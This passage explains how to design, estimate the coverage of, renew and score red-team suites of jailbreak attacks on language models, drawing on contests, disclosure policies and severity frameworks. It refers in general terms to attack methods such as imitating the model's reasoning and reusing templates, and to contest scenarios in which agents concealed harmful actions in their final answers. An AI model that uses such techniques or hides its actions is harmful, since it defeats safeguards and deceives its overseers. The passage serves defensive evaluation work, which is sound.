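The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 kinds, so about 18 are missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which used official and church records to estimate unreported deaths, calculates the missing number directly by multiplying the number of cases found only in the first source by the number found only in the second, then dividing by the number found in both. Here that gives 18 × 12 / 12 = 18 again.

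Chance matters a lot with such small numbers. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula that adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which here gives a total of about 59. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 42 to 75, so the data are compatible with 0 to 33 missing kinds.

The Dutch study lists four assumptions, all of which can fail when people search for attacks:

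| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The total does not change | Someone invents a new attack between the searches |
| Testers can match entries on the two lists | Two teams describe the same attack differently |
| Neither search depends on the other | Both teams have read the same papers |
| Every kind is equally likely to appear on a list | Role-play comes to mind more easily than an attack on an assistant's memory |

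Mistakes in matching can have a large effect on the estimate. If the people comparing the lists fail to recognise two of the 12 shared kinds, the overlap falls to 10, the estimated total rises to 72, and the estimated number missing rises from 18 to 28.

### Why shared habits make the estimate too low

Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, but both teams look only in the places that published research suggests, where they could find 60. The designers find half of those 60, or 30, and the outsiders independently find 40 percent, or 24. The expected overlap is 60 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12.

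The figures are the same as before, so the estimate is again 60. But 58 kinds are now missing from both lists instead of 18. The method has estimated the number of kinds that both teams could find, and nothing in the lists shows that the other 40 exist.

If the teams had searched all 100 kinds independently, both would have found about 30 × 24 / 100 = 7.2 of them. Their common habits raised the overlap to 12, through the same covariance that makes a second reviewer less useful than expected. Since the formula divides by the overlap, a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

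The estimate can also be too high. If the outsiders know the designers' list and avoid it, or earn a prize for unusual attacks, the overlap may fall to 6, which doubles the estimate to 120. A contest that is good at finding new attacks may therefore provide poor data for this method.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often also report it to other databases. A case that appears in one source is then more likely to appear in another, which makes the estimated total too low.

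Studies of software inspection suggest that capture-recapture underestimates more often than it overestimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the underestimates to assumptions that software work does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

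Nobody can test whether two searches were independent from their two lists alone, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. A third list makes this possible. Suppose a third team finds 20 kinds of attack, of which the designers also found 14 and the outsiders 12. If the designers and outsiders searched independently, they should share about 14 × 12 / 20 = 8.4 of these 20. If they share 11, they probably search in similar ways. Analysts can then adjust the estimate for this, or combine the two lists into one, as the Bohol researchers did with two closely connected official sources. Even three lists cannot reveal a kind of attack that all three teams would always overlook.

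If the outsiders did not see the designers' list and had no reason to avoid common attacks, the estimate of 18 missing kinds is probably a minimum, though the small counts make it very uncertain.

### Kinds of attack seen only once

The Good-Turing rule needs only one set of results. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, using the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

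Suppose testers collect 400 successful attacks, and 20 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about:

20 / 400 = 5%

This is because a success picked at random from the 400 has a 5 percent chance of being the only one of its kind. If it is, it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 399.

The 5 percent is a share of future successes, not of kinds. It could come from one missing kind or from a thousand very rare ones. It is therefore consistent with the overlap estimate that 18 of 60 kinds are missing, as long as the missing kinds are rare. Designers who worry about a single catastrophic attack need to know about the rare kinds too.

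*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing rule, from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With *N* independent observations, the estimate has at least a 95 percent chance of being within this distance of the true value:

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 400 successes, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way, so the guarantee allows a true chance anywhere from 0 to 31 percent. The formula covers the worst case, and the estimate will often be much closer. A guarantee of 5 points either way would require about 10,300 successes.

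Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same calculation for deciding when to release software. The result is an upper bound only on average, although they describe it as a conservative one. In one of their simulations, users made 25 reports about a program with 20 equally common defects. The average estimate was 29.3 percent, slightly above the true average of 27.7 percent, but the estimate was below the true value in 47 percent of individual trials.

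The rule also requires testers to record every success. If they keep only one example of each kind of attack, every kind appears exactly once, and the estimate is a meaningless 100 percent. Too many copies make the estimate too low. If one contestant submitted 200 of the 400 successes by reusing a template, removing the extra copies would leave about 200 successes. With the same 20 unique ones, the estimate would rise from 5 percent to 10 percent.

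The figure's meaning depends on where the observations come from. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point by comparing user reports with a fuzzer's results. The fuzzer's results indicate what it is likely to find next, not what users will encounter. Similarly, contest results can be used to estimate the chance that the next success in that contest will be new, but real attackers may have different habits.

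### What goes wrong when attackers change their behaviour

The Good-Turing rule assumes that each observation comes from the same source under the same conditions. Researchers have tested the rule on fuzzers, many of which violate this assumption because they learn from their earlier results.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. Paths that have appeared only once provide evidence about paths that have not appeared. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though AFL adapts as it runs.

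A later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so its early results make the remaining errors look harder to find than they will be. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run many times longer for the true risk to fall that low. The paper also introduces new estimates that allow for this.

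Human attackers adapt too. Suppose most of the 400 successes came from one template that contestants kept reusing because it worked, and the developer then blocks it. Contestants have to try other ideas, and 30 of their next 100 successes are of new kinds. The earlier estimate of 5 percent no longer applies because it was based on contestants who could still use the template.

One proposed remedy for fuzzers is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice, because adaptation should matter less by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this using fuzzers with and without feedback. The plan uses artificial programs whose full extent is known, since nobody knows the full extent of real ones. Attack suites have the same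 problem, and no equivalent of those artificial programs yet exists for attacks that people invent.

The Good-Turing rule can also overestimate the risk, because new items sometimes arrive together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a part that no earlier run had reached. The number of items seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such item. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

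The same correction would suit attacks that combine several mechanisms. If one successful attack contains four mechanisms that appear nowhere else, testers should count it as one new discovery, not four.

Contest organisers can reduce these problems by keeping the system and the prizes unchanged while they collect results, and by counting an attack only once when the same contestant repeats it. They can also check the estimate against later successes. If the estimate is 5 percent, about 10 of the next 200 successes should be of new kinds. If 40 are new, the estimate was too low or the contestants have changed their methods, and the designers should not rely on it.

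## How new findings enter a suite

When a contest or review turns up an attack that a suite lacks, designers have evidence that it worked once against one system, but they need a test that other people can still run next year. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides this work into two stages, exploration and consolidation. During exploration, people or programs search for ways to make a system break its rules. Testers then sort the successes, and during consolidation they turn some of them into repeatable test cases in the permanent suite. Zhou is writing about software such as clinical research platforms, whose makers may have to show an auditor how they tested a feature.

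The permanent suite includes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases that includes earlier failures. It runs automatically whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt templates or the way the system finds documents, or makes a major update to the documents. Testers check the new answers for broken rules, such as a refusal that has become weaker, but don't require them to match the old answers word for word.

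### One attack from report to release

Suppose an outsider reports that a model answered a harmful request after they added text imitating the model's own reasoning. None of the toy suite's eight families covers this attack.

**Reproducing the attack.** Testers repeat the attack on the same version of the model with the same settings, and send the plain request without the attack the same number of times. An attack that works one time in ten often fails several times in a row, so a few failures are no reason to dismiss the report. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think tank's proposal for how the US government should handle such reports, also recommends trying variants of the attack and running it on other developers' models.

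Testers judge how severe the attack is, which determines whom they should tell and how quickly. Two people then apply the written rules for attack families and agree that it belongs in a new one. If the attack had just used an unusual code, they would have added it to the encoding family as another variant.

**Making several versions.** A developer can block one prompt by its wording, so testers write perhaps ten versions that differ in wording, length and layout. They also try the prompt without the imitation reasoning, to confirm that the reasoning made it work. If they keep the five most successful versions, they should measure those five again. For example, if all ten versions really succeed 30 percent of the time and testers try each one ten times, the best five will average about 40 percent through luck alone.

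An attack can produce answers in a form the judge has never scored, which is why MLCommons had to leave one attack out of its results. People should therefore check the judge by scoring a sample of the answers themselves, including some that it marked as failures. Using a simple program also helps wherever the harm is an action. In 32 of the 41 scenarios in the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model to judge whether the agent's final answer concealed that action.

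Applying each of the five new variants to 20 seed requests adds 100 tests to the toy suite, bringing it from 800 to 900. The designers publish a dated release with a new version number, and record what they added, where it came from and which version of the judge they used.

Contest organisers have to do this for thousands of attacks at once. After the spring 2025 contest, the organisers rechecked the successes with a stricter AI judge and took up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that this reduced more than 62,000 successes to 4,700 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine per combination and kept 2,679 of 8,648. These limits stop one weak model from filling the suite, but they don't limit how many attacks use the same mechanism. A template that works in 21 scenarios can still take places in all of them,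 so designers should also set a limit for each attack family.

### Rating severity

Severity should not determine whether an attack enters the suite, because an attack demonstrated on a mild request may use a new mechanism that works equally well on a dangerous one.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December, as reported by Kumari, in *Explained*. The framework has four ratings from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows:

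| Rating | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
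| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The ratings combine into a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The Forum advises people not to rely on the system yet, and stresses that a score of 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless.

A jailbreak's rating can fall even though the safeguard has not improved, because the framework compares the jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use at the time. Anthropic, which published a similar draft in July 2026, gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds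 no capability. Designers should therefore date each rating and keep the test when its rating falls.

Neither draft has a separate rating for how long an attack can keep a model under the attacker's control. CNAS proposes one to distinguish jailbreaks that work for a single message from those that last through a conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

### Reporting and publishing findings

In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores higher for discoverability once it is public, so publishing an attack can raise its severity even if the model hasn't changed. The main reason developers give for restricting publication is that attackers could use a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. The model's answers to the attack may also contain dangerous instructions.

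Google has a different reason for not running a jailbreak disclosure programme, which is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

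In August they published a broader argument that researchers who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers may also break a company's usage rules just by testing its model, and they have no clear legal protection if they do.

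The evidence that reporting routes are missing or restrictive is strong because much of it comes from the companies' own policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies play down reports to protect their reputations or avoid legal liability. That is plausible, since companies grade the reports themselves and often keep their criteria private, but an understaffed safety team could equally explain an unanswered email.

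Developers need time to fix a jailbreak, which justifies delaying publication but not withholding it permanently. In ordinary software, researchers usually give a company a fixed period before they publish a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own period in November from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. These deadlines may not suit jailbreaks, which can be harder to fix completely and may still work on another company's model. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reflects this difference in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of severe flaws that have a feasible fix, and it counts universal jailbreaks among these. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

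Confidentiality also limits what other suites can test. If an attack works on five companies' models but its finder may tell only one of them, the other four cannot add it to their suites. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and report the details to governments and other affected developers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Under Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, anyone can already submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and report it to other companies, although Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

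### Public, private and renewable suites

Publication also affects how long a test stays useful. *LLMail-Inject* released the attacks from its contest as a dataset, so anyone can check them for mistakes and repeat the tests. But developers can also train their models on the same prompts, and a good score may then show only that a model has learned them.

This matters less if a suite claims only to test known attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* announced a public Minimal Standard for Safeguards, also numbered 1.0, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. A developer that trains its model to resist these attacks has improved the model, provided it learns to resist the methods and not just particular wordings.

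Gray Swan, by contrast, uses attacks from its contests in the Frontier Hazard Tracker benchmarks but keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can read the scores and the method, but they cannot check whether a request was harmful or whether the judge scored the answer correctly. Gray Swan offers them other reasons for trust by paying for its public evaluations itself, keeping editorial control and publishing a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy matters because the company also does private evaluations for AI developers, some of which sponsor its contests.

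Companies may also have seen some of the attacks in a private suite used to test their models. After the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Those companies could train on attacks that their competitors had never seen, which might improve their later scores on the benchmark drawn from the contest. The researchers published the testing software but only 95 of the attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model. They gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, so the institutes could check the benchmark on the public's behalf.

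Designers can also publish part of a suite, as Scale AI did with about half of FORTRESS. Knight and colleagues use both parts for the leaderboard. If designers split a suite at random and a model fails 5 percent of the public tests but 20 percent of the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public part.

Renewable suites avoid some of this conflict by replacing their prompts regularly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this with little human work. Starting from 200 HarmBench requests, they ran four existing attack programs against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then kept the 500 prompts that had broken the most models. Every model is tested on the same 500 prompts, so the comparison is fairer than if a program wrote different attacks for each one.

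They also tried choosing the best prompts for each seed request in turn, which kept all 200 requests in the suite. They tested the results on ten models that they had not used to build the suite:

| Set of prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models clearly separated, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Prompts that broke the most models | 81.8% | 32 |
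| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 |

HarmBench is mainly a list of requests to which testers add their own attacks, so it is fairer to compare the selected prompts with randomly chosen ones. Selection raised the success rate by almost 29 percentage points over random choice. But the set with the highest success rate was the least useful for distinguishing between models, because most of its prompts broke most models. It also left out more than a fifth of the seed requests. Designers who want to compare models would do better to choose the best prompts for each request.

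To test whether the set could be renewed, Zhang and colleagues built another one without any of the original 500 prompts. The two sets' rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.822, with only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changing order. A new edition can give nearly the same ranking with entirely different prompts.

However, the new prompts come from the same attack programs, which a developer could also run to train its model on thousands of similar prompts. Renewing the prompts therefore protects much better against memorisation than against a developer training on the same methods. It also adds no new attack family until somebody adds a new attack program, so designers still need contests like Gray Swan's, although these cost more. Zhang and colleagues do not consider their method a replacement for red teaming.

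### Comparing scores between releases

After a suite changes, a higher attack success rate may mean that the system is weaker or that the attacks are stronger. Designers can start by recording what each score refers to. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how the security company Irregular does this for FrontierCyber, which tests how well AI models can attack real systems. Each evaluation has a dated snapshot of the challenges, system versions, goals, settings and scoring rules.

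A snapshot shows which scores readers can compare, but it does not make scores comparable across releases. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise its attack families as new jailbreaks emerge while keeping results comparable over time. One way to do both is to keep a core set of tests fixed, change the rest with each release, and run old systems on the new release.

Suppose the toy suite has 600 core tests and 200 rotating ones. System A was tested on release 1, and system B comes out in time for release 2:

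| Tests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Core (600) | 8% | 5% |
| Rotating part of release 1 (200) | 16% | Not run |
| Rotating part of release 2 (200) | 40% | 30% |
| All of release 1 | 10% | Not run |
| All of release 2 | 16% | 11.25% |

A is weaker than B when both are run on release 2, though comparing A's original score of 10 percent with B's 11.25 percent would suggest the opposite. A also does worse on the core, but that result is weaker evidence because B's developer has had more time to train against the core.

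Even the comparison on release 2 may be unfair to A. If contestants found the new attacks by attacking A, the designers selected those attacks because they work on A. In the spring 2025 contest, attacks generally worked best on the models they were written for. Designers should therefore record which system each attack first broke, and check whether B still does better on attacks found on other systems.

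Companies also retire old models, and then nobody outside can test them again. Designers can include a few open-weight models in every release, because they can keep copies of those and rerun them for years. They should also store the systems' answers. If a later release uses a new judge, designers can use it to rescore the old answers and measure how much of a change in the success rate comes from the judge.
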